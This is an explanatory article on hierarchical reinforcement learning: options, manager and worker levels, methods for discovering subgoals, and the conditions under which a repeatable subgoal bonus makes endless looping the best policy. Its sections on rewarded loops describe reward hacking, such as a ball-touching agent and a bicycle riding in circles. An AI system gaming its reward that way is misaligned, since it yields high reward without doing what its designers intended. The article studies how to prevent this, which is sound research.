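# Learned subgoals and unintended looping behaviour in hierarchical reinforcement learning

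## What is a subgoal in reinforcement learning, and which behaviour is unintended?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward over time. The reward is a number the environment returns after each action. Hierarchical reinforcement learning divides the agent into levels. An upper level picks intermediate aims, called subgoals, and a lower level learns the individual actions that reach them. In some systems a programmer writes the subgoals, while in others the agent finds them through its own learning process, and they are called discovered subgoals. Either way, a subgoal is only a means of completing the task. The unintended behaviour is looping, in which an agent returns to the same intermediate state over and over and never finishes the task. A badly handled subgoal is one of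 several possible reasons for this.

### Two rooms, a key and a door

In a small example grid world, a doorway connects two rooms. The agent starts in the first room, and its task is to open a locked door in the second, which also holds the key. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) gives both a two-room grid and a locked door with a key as examples of bottlenecks, which are small sets of states that an agent has to pass through to reach the rest of its environment.

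A state describes the situation at one moment, which here consists of the agent's cell and the key's location. The agent has seven actions: four moves, picking up the key, putting it down and opening the door. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The task reward represents what the designer wants done. It is 1 for opening the door and 0 for everything else. The episode ends when the door opens.

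The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how fast rewards lose weight with delay. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) gives the example of a corridor with a reward of 1 at one end and no reward elsewhere. With γ = 0, only the last step before the goal has any value. With γ = 1, a step towards the goal and a step away from it have the same value in the middle of the corridor, since the agent can always turn round later. With γ = 0.9, the shortest path is best. The γ = 1 case matters for looping because a detour doesn't reduce the total reward as long as the agent eventually reaches the goal.

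The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state under a given policy. Suppose the agent needs 19 moves to reach the key, one action to pick it up, nine moves to reach the door and one action to open it. With γ = 0.9 and the best policy, the starting state has a value of 0.9²⁹, or about 0.05. The value is 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, just after the agent picks up the key, and 1 when it is in front of the door with the key. The value in front of the door without the key is about 0.14, because the agent has to go back for the key and return.

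Picking up the key earns a reward of exactly 0, but having it makes a large difference to value, which comes entirely from later rewards. Philosophers and AI safety researchers make a related distinction between a terminal goal, which an agent values for itself, and an instrumental goal, which it values only because it leads to another. In this task, opening the door is the terminal goal and holding the key is instrumental. If someone welded the door shut, a correct value estimate for the key would fall to zero.

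### Options

The usual formal tool for multi-step behaviour comes from Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. They define an option, a reusable course of action, as a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩:

- I is the initiation set, the states in which the option may start.
- π is the option's own policy, which selects actions while the option runs.
- β is the termination rule. For each state s, β(s) is the probability that the option stops on arriving there.

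An option for fetching the key might have an initiation set containing every state in which the agent is in the second room without the key. Under the option's policy π, the agent walks to the key and picks it up. The termination rule β equals 1 once the agent holds the key and 0 before that. To run the option, the agent repeatedly takes an action drawn from π, observes the new state, and stops with the probability that β gives for that state. The upper level chooses again only after the option ends.

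An ordinary action is an option that always lasts one step, so options extend the normal set of actions and need not replace it. The definition has hardly changed since 1999. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the same triple as the most widely used formalism of its kind, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) also builds on it.

The termination rule can leave an option stuck in a loop. In what Sutton and colleagues call a Markov option, β depends only on the current state, so termination cannot depend on how long the option has been running. If the policy walks into a wall and β is 0 there, the agent will keep walking into the wall until something else ends the episode. Sutton and colleagues therefore also allow options whose decisions depend on everything since the option began, which makes a time-out possible. Klissarov and colleagues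 note that implementations often add a maximum number of steps, H, for this reason. A constant 1/H chance of stopping at each step gives the same expected duration without tracking elapsed time.

### Managers and workers

In many hierarchical agents, an upper level called the manager chooses subgoals or options, and a lower level called the worker carries them out. The terms go back to feudal reinforcement learning, which Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 1993. As The Gradient's *The Promise of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* explains, it follows two principles. Information hiding means the manager sees the environment only at the coarse scale of its own choices. Reward hiding means the worker receives its reward for reaching the manager's subgoal, whether or not the overall task succeeds.

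The worker's internal reward is a pseudo-reward. Klissarov and colleagues distinguish it from the environment's reward on the ground that it arises inside the agent. For a bottleneck state b, a typical pseudo-reward is 1 when the agent reaches b and 0 otherwise. In the key task the division looks like this:

| | Manager | Worker |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses | Doorway, key or door as the current subgoal | Single moves, pick-up, put-down, opening |
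| Acts | When an option ends | At every step |
| Maximises | Task reward: 1 when the door opens | Pseudo-reward: 1 on reaching the current subgoal |

In *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues (2016) built an agent on this pattern. The worker maximises Σγᵏrₖ(g), the discounted sum of internal rewards for reaching subgoal g. The manager maximises Σγᵏfₖ, the discounted sum of rewards from the environment. According to The Gradient, the option-critic architecture has no internal reward and uses the task reward to train both levels. *S3* (2026) adds an internal reward for the manager when it chooses subgoals that the current worker can reach reliably. One therefore has to check which rewards each level of a system is maximising before calling the system's behaviour a mistake.

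Under the standard split, a worker that fetches the key receives its full pseudo-reward even if the door never opens. The way the option ends normally prevents the worker from collecting this reward repeatedly. Sutton and colleagues attach a subgoal value to the states where an option stops, for instance +1 for the target hallway and 0 for the wrong one. The worker receives that value once, on termination, and control returns to the manager. The manager receives none of the pseudo-reward, so it has no incentive to select the key option again. Rewarded repetition requires a gap in this arrangement, such as an option that continues after reaching its subgoal or a manager that is also rewarded when the worker succeeds. Sutton and colleagues assumed that the subgoals were given and did not address where they come from.

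### Why use a hierarchy at all

The first advantage is that the manager makes fewer decisions. A solution to the key task takes 30 actions but only three options: go to the doorway, fetch the key, open the door. With seven actions to choose from at each step, there are about 2 × 10²⁵ sequences of 30 actions, compared with 27 sequences of three options. The advantage is real but smaller than these counts suggest, because many of the long sequences also open the door and the worker has to learn its options first.

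Shorter sequences also make credit assignment easier, which means working out which earlier decisions led to a reward. A flat agent, one without levels, has to assign credit for the open door across 30 steps, while the manager assigns it across three. For each option, the manager records the discounted task reward received while the option ran and treats the whole run as one decision.

The third benefit is better exploration, especially when reward is sparse, that is, zero almost everywhere. An agent that has never opened the door has no task reward to learn from. It can still practise reaching doorways and keys, and a worker that commits to a destination gets further than one that picks each step at random. Kulkarni and colleagues tested this on a row of six states. The leftmost state ends the episode and gives a reward of 1 if the agent has already visited the rightmost state, and 0.01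 if it has not. Like the key, the rightmost state gives no reward itself. Moving right succeeds only half the time. A standard flat learner learned to go straight to the left end and collect 0.01. The hierarchical agent, which received an internal reward for reaching whichever state it chose as a goal, averaged about 0.13 over ten runs.

They then tested the hierarchical agent on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player has to reach a key and carry it to a door. The agent reached about 400 points per episode. A basic deep Q-network, a flat learner that estimates action values with a neural network, scored 0, and the best earlier system that they cite averaged 4.16. Two details limit what this result shows about discovered subgoals. The game awards 100 points for the key and 300 for the door, so the key earns points as well as being needed for the door. The candidate subgoals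 also came from an object detector that the researchers had built for the purpose. The agent learned which objects to aim for and in what order, but it did not find the candidates by itself.

Hierarchy also has drawbacks. A fixed set of options may leave out the best behaviour, and Klissarov and colleagues warn that discovering a good hierarchy can take more experience than solving the task with a flat agent. The manager also learns from little data, with roughly a tenth as many observations as the worker according to *S3*. Its estimates are therefore normally poor, at least early in training.

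### Loops, rewarded and unrewarded

A loop here means a repeated sequence of states or actions that brings no progress on the task. The definition requires a lack of progress because repetition is often sensible. In the six-state row, the agent often has to try moving right several times before it works, so a policy that gave up after one failure would be worse.

Behaviour is unintended when it departs from what the designer wanted, and a loop can do this in two ways. In a rewarded loop, the signal that the agent is maximising rewards the repetition. The agent may be maximising it perfectly, and the fault lies in the signal. This is a form of reward hacking, which means getting high reward without the result that the designer had in mind. In an unrewarded loop, no training signal rewards the repetition, so the agent is failing by the training signal as well as by the designer's intent.

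Suppose an observer watches the agent in the second room repeatedly pick up the key and put it down. This behaviour could have at least four causes.

The designer may have written a reward that encourages the loop. Sparse reward makes learning slow, so designers often add rewards for intermediate progress, such as 0.1 for every pick-up. This practice is called reward shaping. Murphy describes a football-playing agent that is rewarded for touching the ball and might learn to touch and untouch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. This case involves no discovered subgoal, because a person chose to reward touching the ball.

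The reward may come from a learned reward model. When success is hard to define with a formula, researchers train a second model to judge it from examples. Murphy describes MineCLIP, which compares the last few frames of the video game *Minecraft* with a goal in plain language, such as shearing a sheep for wool. He reports no looping with MineCLIP. But a model that scores short clips by how closely they match "the agent picks up the key" could rate the tenth pick-up as highly as the first, because the clip doesn't show the previous nine.

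A subgoal can also be discovered by the agent's learning process rather than chosen by a person. The process may have identified holding the key as a bottleneck and attached a pseudo-reward to it. If each new pick-up earns the pseudo-reward again and the agent can undo the pick-up, it can keep collecting the pseudo-reward by repeating the cycle. Whether this earns more than finishing the task depends on the sizes of the rewards and on the discount factor.

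Finally, an agent may loop because of a fault in memory or estimation, even when no reward encourages it. Murphy uses the term perceptual aliasing for situations that look identical but require different actions. An agent whose camera shows only the wall ahead receives the same picture just before and just after picking up a key. Without memory, its policy must assign the same action probabilities in both cases, so the agent may lift and drop the key many times before it happens to walk away.

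Wrong value estimates can also cause a loop, even when the agent sees everything. In the example above, standing over the key without holding it is worth about 0.35, but suppose the agent estimates it at 0.45. Once it holds the key, walking to the door is worth 0.39, but putting the key down appears to be worth 0.9 × 0.45, or about 0.41. So it puts the key down, and then the best action is to pick it up again. If learning continues, each round lowers the estimate and the loop soon ends. If training has stopped, the estimates no longer change and the loop can last indefinitely.

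These accounts predict different responses to further training. More training strengthens a loop that earns reward and tends to remove one caused by a bad estimate, but it cannot help an agent that lacks the memory to tell two situations apart. A record of every reward signal at every step would show which loops earn reward, and the source of that reward would then show whether a designer, a trained judge or the agent's own discovery process was responsible. Mixed cases are possible. For instance, a shaping bonus may still inflate the agent's estimates after a designer has removed it.

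An agent's actions alone rarely show which subgoal it is pursuing. Sutton and colleagues note that when an agent runs multi-step options, its next action depends on the current option as well as the state, so two agents in the same grid cell with the same key can act differently, or act alike for different reasons. If an agent has a separate manager, a researcher can read out the current subgoal. But Klissarov and colleagues also count as hierarchical a single neural network that holds its options only implicitly in its parameters, and such a network has no explicit list of subgoals to inspect.

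## How do agents discover their own subgoals?

In the key task, a programmer could list the doorway, the key and the door as subgoals. A discovery method has to produce such a list, or an equivalent, from the agent's own experience. Klissarov and colleagues describe most methods as variations on one cycle. The agent acts and stores its experience. A specification step turns that experience into objectives, usually one pseudo-reward per subgoal. The worker trains on those pseudo-rewards, the manager learns when to use the resulting options, and the cycle repeats.

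The methods differ mainly in what they compute from the data to decide that a state is worth reaching. Some run this specification step once, before the agent starts using the options. Others repeat it throughout training, so the pseudo-reward changes while the worker is still learning to maximize it.

### Bottlenecks in a graph

An early family of methods treats the environment as a graph. Each state is a node, and an edge joins two states if a single action leads from one to the other. These methods then search the graph for bottlenecks.

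Take two rooms of three by three cells, side by side, with a single edge joining the middle cells of the facing walls. Each room has 12 edges inside it, so the whole graph has 25. A cut divides the nodes into two groups, A and B, and its size is the number of edges that run between them. The normalised cut, a score that Shi and Malik introduced for dividing up images, also takes the size of the groups into account:

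Ncut(A, B) = cut(A, B)/vol(A) + cut(A, B)/vol(B)

Here vol(A) is the number of edges at each node in A, added together, so an edge inside A counts twice. The cut at the door has the lowest score. It severs one edge and leaves a volume of 25 on each side, so its score is 1/25 + 1/25 = 0.08. Cutting off the far column of one room severs three edges. That column has a volume of 7 and the rest of the graph has 43, so the score is 3/7 + 3/43, or about 0.50.

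Dividing by volume matters more when the door is wide. If all three pairs of facing cells were joined, separating the rooms would cut three edges, while separating a single far corner would cut only two. Choosing the cut with the fewest edges would therefore isolate the corner. The normalised score is still much lower for the cut at the door, at about 0.22 compared with 1.04 for the corner.

Q-Cut, which Menache and colleagues published in 2002, uses a plain cut between a start state and a goal state. It weights each edge by its transition probabilities and finds the set of edges with the lowest total weight whose removal separates the two states. The subgoals are the states on the far side of those edges. With the start in the left room and the goal in the right, the subgoal is the door. If the start and goal are in opposite corners of the left room, cutting at the door doesn't separate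 them, and the cut with the lowest weight isolates one of the corners. The method then returns either the goal itself or the cells next to the start, neither of which helps much. Q-Cut also needs a graph of the whole state space, whereas a successor called L-Cut builds a small graph from the states visited in a single episode.

Betweenness measures how often a state lies on the shortest paths between other states. For a state v, the score is

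b(v) = Σ (σₛₜ(v)/σₛₜ) wₛₜ

where the sum runs over pairs of other states s and t, σₛₜ is the number of shortest paths from s to t, and σₛₜ(v) is the number of those that pass through v. With every weight wₛₜ set to 1 and each pair counted once, either door cell scores 77. The centre of a room scores about 41, and a far corner about 1.3. The door cell scores so high because every path between the rooms has to use it.

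Diverse density, which McGovern and Barto proposed in 2001, requires no graph, but each run must be labelled a success or a failure. For each state, the method multiplies the probability of finding it in each successful run by the probability of not finding it in each failed one. It estimates the probability of finding a state in a run as the number of visits divided by the length of the run. Suppose the agent starts in the left room with its goal in the right, and it has two successes and two failures of ten steps each. The door cell appears once in each success and never in a failure, so it scores 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The centre of the left room also appears once in each success, but it appears four times in each failure, so it scores only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.0036. A drawback of this estimate is that lingering in a cell during a successful run raises that cell's score.

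Once a method has chosen a bottleneck, the worker usually learns an option that can start anywhere and is trained with a pseudo-reward for reaching the bottleneck. Klissarov and colleagues note that some of these methods, including diverse density, can't find bottlenecks until the agent has solved the task several times. Such methods speed up later learning, but they can't help the agent solve the task for the first time.

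A method from 2004 called relative novelty works earlier in training. It gives each state a novelty score that falls with the number of visits, such as one over the square root of the count. For each moment, it then divides the average novelty of the states visited just after by the average of those visited just before. If the agent has visited each cell of the left room 100 times and each cell of the right room four times, stepping through the door from left to right raises novelty from 0.1 to 0.5, a ratio of 5. Steps within a room give a ratio near 1. The door becomes a subgoal because it leads somewhere unfamiliar, and it stops being one as the right room becomes familiar.

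### Eigenvectors of the graph

Spectral methods get their subgoals from the same graph through linear algebra. Let A be the adjacency matrix, with a 1 for each pair of connected states, and let D be a diagonal matrix holding the number of edges at each state. The normalised graph Laplacian is

L = D^(−1/2) (D − A) D^(−1/2)

An eigenvector of L assigns one number to each state, and its eigenvalue measures how sharply those numbers change between neighbouring states. The smallest eigenvalue is always 0 and doesn't help locate the rooms. The eigenvector for the second-smallest eigenvalue changes as gradually as possible while still having both positive and negative values.

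In the two rooms, that second eigenvalue is about 0.046. If we divide each entry of its eigenvector by the square root of the cell's edge count and rescale, the values along the middle row are 1.00, 0.86, 0.48, −0.48, −0.86 and −1.00. The sign change and the largest jump between neighbours are both at the door. This is a softer form of the normalised cut, since it gives each cell a number instead of assigning it to one side.

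One might expect the door to be the subgoal again, but often it isn't. An eigenoption, the best-known option of this type, pays the worker for movement along the eigenvector:

r(s, s′) = eᵀ(φ(s′) − φ(s))

where φ(s) is a vector of features describing state s. With one feature per cell, the reward is simply the change in the eigenvector's value. Reversing the sign of the row above, a worker walking from left to right earns 0.14, 0.38, 0.96, 0.38 and 0.14. Crossing the door is the best-paid step, but walking on still pays, so the option ends at the far wall of the other room. The agent passes through the bottleneck on the way to somewhere remote. That suits exploration, which is what Machado and colleagues designed eigenoptions for.

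Writing the graph down is impractical in large environments. The agent can instead learn the successor representation, a table of how often it can expect to visit each state, with later visits counting for less. The agent can learn this table step by step from experience, and the table's eigenvectors match those of the Laplacian. Neural networks can also estimate the eigenvectors directly. Theophilou and Şimşek (2025) added visit counts to the Laplacian representation, and Klissarov and colleagues report that the resulting options explored small tabular environments better than earlier options did.

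Machado and Bowling (2016), in *Learning Purposeful Behaviour in the Absence of Rewards*, used a related approach based on changes in features. At each step, the agent stores the difference between its current and previous feature vectors. Singular value decomposition, which summarises a table by its main directions of variation, then groups the features that change together. In their example, an agent happens to leave a building. Temperature, light and ground underfoot all change at once, and the decomposition merges them into a single direction corresponding to being outside. Machado and Bowling call such a direction an eigenpurpose. The agent learns one option that produces the change and another that produces its opposite.

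"A Laplacian Framework for Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning" proves that every option learned from an eigenpurpose has at least one state where it stops. The pseudo-reward for a move is the change in potential, where a state's potential is how far its features lie along the eigenpurpose. No move from the state with the highest potential can raise it further, so stopping there is at least as good as moving. Leaving and returning doesn't help, because the agent loses as much reward by leaving as it gains by returning, and the later gain is discounted.

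The test environment was a ring of 4,096 states with no reward. The agent could step left or right, and it saw its position as a 12-digit binary number. In each of six rounds it collected 1,000 transitions, choosing at random among single steps and the options it had found in earlier rounds. A random walk of 1,000 single steps typically ends only about 32 states from its start, so the first round covers very little of the ring. The options grew longer over successive rounds and carried the agent further from its starting point. This is good evidence that the method extends exploration on a simple ring. The ring has no task, so we can't tell from this test whether the options would help with one.

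### Outliers and clusters

Both kinds of graph method work poorly in large environments, partly because they need a good map of which states connect and partly because they can return too many candidate subgoals. Rafati and Noelle (2018), in *Learning Representations in Model-Free Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, say that a Laplacian method applied to the first screen of *Montezuma's Revenge* produced thousands of candidates, and that there were only game-specific rules of thumb for choosing among them. Their own method searches for subgoals in the memory of recent transitions that many agents already keep for training.

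The method finds subgoals in two passes. The first looks for anomalies, which are transitions that differ sharply from the rest. These are mostly transitions with an unusually large reward or a sudden change in the whole state, such as a switch to a new game screen. The state at the end of each anomalous transition becomes a subgoal. The second pass runs K-means clustering on the remaining data, dividing it into K groups so that each item is close to the centre of its group. These centres also become subgoals. In the two small rooms, K = 2 would give the middle cell of each room. The worker reaches a cluster subgoal by entering any state in that cluster, so it completes "go to the right-hand room" as soon as it reaches the door.

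Their first experiment used four connected rooms containing a key and a lock. Reaching the key earned 10 points, reaching the lock with the key earned 40, and bumping into a wall lost the agent 2 points. The worker received a pseudo-reward of +1 for reaching its subgoal and −1 or less for every other step. After 100 episodes of random walking, the anomaly pass had found the key and the lock. With K = 4, the cluster centres lay near the middle of each room. The researchers then trained the manager, worker and subgoal discovery together for 100,000 episodes. The agent succeeded in more than 90% of episodes early in training and in all of them after about 40,000. Setting K to 6 or 8 made no significant difference.

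A flat agent with a comparable network learned to reach the key and then stayed in that area. Rafati and Noelle attribute this to the high reward near the key. Perceptual aliasing probably contributed too, because the state recorded the agent's position but not whether it was holding the key. The hierarchical agent avoided this problem because its manager switched subgoals once the worker had reached the key, so the current subgoal served as a crude memory. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of discovered subgoals from the benefit of memory. It also doesn't show a discovered subgoal trapping an agent, because the flat agent had no subgoals and the designers had set the 10-point reward.

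In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the worker first trained for 2.5 million steps to move around the opening screen. Subgoal discovery ran every 100,000 steps and ended with 11 subgoals, including the key, the doors, ladders and a rope. After about 2 million steps of joint training, the agent regularly collected the full 400 points available in the room, about the same score as Kulkarni and colleagues' agent, which relied on hand-built object detection. The discovery method also had a hand-built part, an edge detector that supplied the places the worker practised reaching in the first phase.

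A discovery method can only choose among states the agent has seen. Rafati and Noelle (2019), in *Efficient Exploration through Intrinsic Motivation Learning for Unsupervised Subgoal Discovery*, measured how much of the four-room environment their agents visited. The agents visited 67% of states when the worker learned to reach discovered subgoals but the manager chose among them at random, and 100% when the manager learned as well. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a random walk found only two ladders and the rope, which is not enough to discover the key.

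### Skills that can be told apart

Another family doesn't look for special states at all. It asks for a set of behaviours, usually called skills, that differ enough for an observer to tell which one is running. Diversity Is All You Need, or DIAYN, which Eysenbach and colleagues published in 2019, is the standard example. It labels each skill with a code z and maximises

I(s; z) + H(a|s) − I(a; z|s)

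The first term is the mutual information between the states an agent visits and the skill it is running, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The second term rewards varied actions. The last term subtracts the information that the actions alone provide about the skill, so skills have to lead the agent to different states and not just make it move differently.

Nobody can compute the first term exactly in a large environment, so DIAYN trains a second network, the discriminator, to guess the skill from the state. Training repeats four steps. The agent draws a skill at random, follows it for a fixed number of steps, updates the discriminator on the states it visited, and then updates the skill with the pseudo-reward

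r(s) = log q(z|s) − log p(z)

where q(z|s) is the discriminator's probability for the correct skill and p(z) is the probability of drawing that skill in the first place. With two equally likely skills and natural logarithms, a state where the discriminator is 90% sure of the right answer pays 0.59. A state that gives nothing away pays 0, and one that suggests the wrong skill costs 1.61 if the discriminator gives the right one only 10%.

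In the two rooms, one skill might settle in the left room and the other in the right, but two skills that settle in opposite corners of the left room would do just as well. Once the discriminator identifies the skills with certainty, each receives the maximum reward of log 2, or 0.69, per step, however close together the corners are. This helps explain why such skills often cover only a small area, a weakness that Klissarov and colleagues point out. Later methods change the discriminator's input or add an explicit incentive for large movements.

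A bottleneck option receives reward only once, on arrival, and then ends, whereas DIAYN gives reward at every step until time runs out. A DIAYN skill that has found a recognisable corner therefore gains reward by staying there.

### Subgoals learned from the task reward

The option-critic, which Bacon and colleagues introduced in 2017, trains options on the task reward without specifying any subgoals. It gradually adjusts the manager's choices, each option's policy and each option's termination rule to increase return. When the agent arrives in a state s, the termination update compares the value of continuing the current option o to the average value of choosing again.

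A(s, o) = q(s, o) − v(s)

Training makes an option more likely to stop in states where A, the estimated advantage of continuing over switching, is negative, and less likely to stop where A is positive. Any subgoal is implicit in the states where the option tends to stop. Bacon and colleagues found that their options often stopped at bottlenecks, even though the method has no explicit term for bottlenecks. Options trained this way can also collapse into single actions or into one option that never ends.

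FeUdal Networks (FuN) keeps explicit subgoals, but the manager learns them. Vezhnevets and colleagues built it in 2017 on the older feudal scheme. A network converts the agent's observations into a vector, and the manager outputs a direction in that learned space. The worker's pseudo-reward is the average cosine similarity between the manager's recent directions and the agent's actual movement since each was set. The manager trains on the task reward. When the outcome is better than expected, its update shifts the chosen direction towards the agent's actual movement.

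HIRO, from Nachum and colleagues in 2018, replaces direction with displacement. If the agent is in state sₜ and the manager outputs gₜ, the worker earns

r = −‖sₜ + gₜ − sₜ₊₁‖

which is minus the distance between where the manager wanted the agent and where it ended up. Suppose the manager's output is (3, 0), meaning three units to the right, and the worker moves one unit right. HIRO pays −2, because the agent is still two units short. Cosine similarity would pay the maximum of 1, because the direction is correct. So a FuN worker aims for a heading while a HIRO worker aims for a place. Director, which Hafner and colleagues published in 2022, combines a manager and worker with a world model, a learned simulation of the environment. The world model can turn a goal back into an image, so a person can see what the manager has asked for. That makes Director unusually easy to inspect.

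Veeriah and colleagues (2021) use the task reward to learn the pseudo-rewards, through two nested loops. In the inner loop, each option's policy trains on its own pseudo-reward, while the manager trains on the task reward minus a small penalty for switching options. The updated agent then collects fresh experience. The outer loop uses this experience to estimate how small changes to each pseudo-reward or termination rule would have altered the policies the inner loop produced, and whether those altered policies would have obtained more task reward. It then makes the changes that help. In the key task, the method would raise the pseudo-reward for picking up the key only if training a worker on that pseudo-reward led to more open doors.

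Skill chaining, an older method, works backwards from the goal. The first option learns to reach the goal, and a classifier learns which states that option usually succeeds from. Those states become the subgoal of a second option, and the process repeats until an option can start from the agent's initial state. In the locked-door example, the first such subgoal would be for the agent to be near the door, holding the key. The method can't begin until the agent has reached the goal through exploration or has been given demonstrations that reach it.

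### Task-blind and task-driven discovery

A method is task-blind if, given the same experience, it would score a subgoal the same regardless of the agent's task. It is task-driven if the task reward, or at least the goal, affects which subgoals it chooses. Several methods fall in between.

| Method | How the task enters the choice of subgoal |
|---|---|
| Diverse density | Through the division of runs into successes and failures |
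| Q-Cut | Through the goal state |
| Betweenness | Only when expected reward supplies the weights |
| L-Cut, relative novelty | Not at all |
| Laplacian eigenvectors, eigenpurposes | Not at all |
| Outliers and clusters | Through large rewards in the outlier pass, barely in the clustering |
| DIAYN | Not at all |
| Option-critic | Through the training of every part |
| FuN, HIRO, Director | Through the manager that outputs the goals |
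| Veeriah and colleagues | Through the outer loop that adjusts the pseudo-rewards |
| Skill chaining | Through the goal at the end of the chain |

An agent can get its subgoals without regard to the task and still have a manager that trains on the task reward to learn which subgoals to use.

A discovered subgoal can lower the agent's return. In the two small rooms, suppose the agent starts in the centre of the left room and its goal is a far corner of the same room, two moves away. The normalised cut still identifies the door as the subgoal, because the graph hasn't changed. An agent that takes the door option first needs one move to reach the door and three more to reach the goal. With a reward of 1 on arrival and γ = 0.9, its return falls from 0.9 to about 0.73. The worker still receives its full pseudo-reward for reaching the door.

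A subgoal can also be entirely irrelevant to the task. For example, the first room of the key task could contain a lamp whose switch changes four features of the agent's view. Suppose that in 1,000 random steps the agent flips the switch 100 times and picks up the key once, which changes one feature. If no other step changes those features, the decomposition from Machado and Bowling gives the lamp's direction a singular value of √(100 × 4) = 20 and the key's a value of 1. Their experiment kept only directions with a value above 1, to discard noise, so the lamp would become a subgoal and the key would not. The method selects the lamp because it is easy to reach, and has no data showing that the lamp is irrelevant to opening the door.

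Lowering the threshold would make the key a subgoal again, but it would also add a good deal of noise. The usual defence is that the manager will learn which subgoals are useful. Rafati and Noelle rely on this for one of their own problem cases. A large penalty is as anomalous as a large reward, so their method can select a disastrous state as a subgoal, and they expect the manager to learn to avoid such states as long as there aren't too many. This defence is reasonable when the manager receives enough task reward to learn from, but much weaker when reward is sparse, which is when designers most want subgoals. Until the agent has opened the door once, the manager has no reason to value the key more than the lamp.

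Klissarov and colleagues cite work by Jong and colleagues in 2008 and by Solway and colleagues in 2014 showing that options well suited to one task can badly hurt performance on another. The same overview gives the best argument for task-blind discovery, which is reuse. The doors in a building stay the same when the goal moves, so an agent that expects many tasks there can use them as subgoals in all of them. An agent with only one task may spend more effort finding the doors than it saves by using them.

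Task-driven methods have the opposite weakness, since they need an informative task reward before they can find any subgoals. In a feudal system with sparse reward, the manager is poorly trained and may output goals from which the worker learns little. Subgoals learned from the task reward also depend on the training tasks and may not be useful elsewhere. If Veeriah and colleagues' method had trained only on locked doors, it would presumably keep rewarding the agent for collecting keys in a building where every door is open, at least until the outer loop had enough data from the new building to adjust.

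Tse and colleagues (2025) tried to narrow the gap by deriving options from a representation of the environment that takes reward into account as well as connections. In this representation, two cells separated by a region of negative reward can be far apart even if the path between them is short. According to Klissarov and colleagues, these options explored noticeably differently from purely spatial ones when parts of the environment carried negative reward.

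Ivanov and colleagues, also in 2025, looked directly for the options that would most reduce the average cost of getting from any state to any other, rather than using indirect scores such as betweenness. The tasks can differ in start and goal but share the same layout. In the two rooms, the average shortest path between different cells is about 3.24 moves. Adding an option that moves between the two room centres in either direction as a single decision lowers the average to about 2.76 decisions. Finding the best set of options for this objective is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, so they use an approximation with a guaranteed limit on its error. The guarantee applies to the average over tasks, so a particular option may not help with a given task.

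## When does rewarding a subgoal make looping the best policy?

A badly placed subgoal may only send an agent on a short detour, as the door did when the goal was in the same room. But if the agent can collect a bonus repeatedly, it may never finish the task. Whether this happens depends on the size of the bonus, the length of the loop, the distance to the end of the task and the discount factor.

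### The value of a repeatable bonus

Suppose the agent earns a bonus b each time it reaches a subgoal, and it can leave and come back in L steps. Counted from the first payment, looping forever is worth

b + γᴸb + γ²ᴸb + … = b/(1 − γᴸ)

With b = 1, L = 2 and γ = 0.99, which could describe an agent stepping back and forth through a doorway, this comes to about 50.3. If the agent instead takes the bonus once and finishes the task 20 steps later for a reward of 10, it gets 1 + 0.99²⁰ × 10, or about 9.2. Looping is the best policy here, and better training only makes the agent more likely to find it. The final reward must exceed about 60 before finishing wins. In general, finishing n steps later for a reward R is better only if

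R > bγᴸ⁻ⁿ/(1 − γᴸ)

With a constant bonus, the value of looping for k rounds and then finishing is a weighted average of the values of looping forever and finishing at once, so it can't beat the better of the two. If another round is worthwhile now, it will be just as worthwhile afterwards, because the agent will be back in the same state.

A fading bonus only delays completion of the task. If the nth visit gives a bonus of 1/√n, like the novelty score in relative novelty, and the other numbers stay the same, the best policy collects 36 bonuses and then finishes. A time limit visible to the agent has a similar effect, since the agent can loop until it has just enough time left to complete the task.

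In the key task, a bonus of 0.1 for each pick-up is enough to cause a loop, even though the reward for opening the door is ten times as large. With γ = 0.9, repeatedly picking up the key and putting it down, forever, gives a discounted return of 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53. Picking it up once and opening the door ten steps later gives 0.1 + 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.45. Any bonus above about 0.082 makes the loop better. With γ = 0.99, that threshold falls to about 0.018 because later pick-ups are discounted less.

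Lowering γ does not reliably prevent looping. In the doorway example, the final reward needed to make finishing better than looping falls from about 60 at γ = 0.99 to 26 at γ = 0.95, but rises to 154 at γ = 0.8. Heavy discounting shrinks the bonuses from later rounds, but it also shrinks the final reward, which is 20 steps away. With γ = 1, no finite reward for finishing is large enough. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives an example with a row of states, a penalty of 1 point per step and a reward of 100 points at the goal. If each step to the right earns 3 extra points, a step right and a step back earn 1 point in total, and the agent can repeat them without limit.

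The risk of ending the episode early reduces the value of a loop. If each round through the doorway has a one-in-ten chance of ending the episode, looping is worth only about 8.5, so finishing for a reward of 10 is again the better policy.

Some tasks restart after each success, so an agent that finishes can keep collecting reward. We can then compare the two policies by their average reward per step. Looping yields b/L, while finishing repeatedly yields (R + b)/N, where N is the number of steps in a full run. In the key task with a bonus of 0.1, looping yields 0.05 per step and finishing repeatedly yields about 0.037 (1.1/30), so looping is still the better policy.

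### Rewarding progress without paying for loops

By 1998, researchers had seen a simulated bicycle ride in circles because its reward paid for progress. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to reward progress that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. Each move from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

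F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the task reward. Their theorem states that this leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged.

In the key task, let the potential be 1 while the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.99. The shaping reward is then 0.99 for picking up the key and −1 for putting it down. If the agent puts the key down one step after picking it up, the −1 is discounted to −0.99 and the two rewards cancel. If the agent carries the key to the door instead, it receives −0.01 on each of the nine moves and −1 when it opens the door and the potential returns to zero. After discounting, these also cancel the 0.99. Shaping therefore adds nothing to the return in either case, so which policy is better depends only on the task reward.

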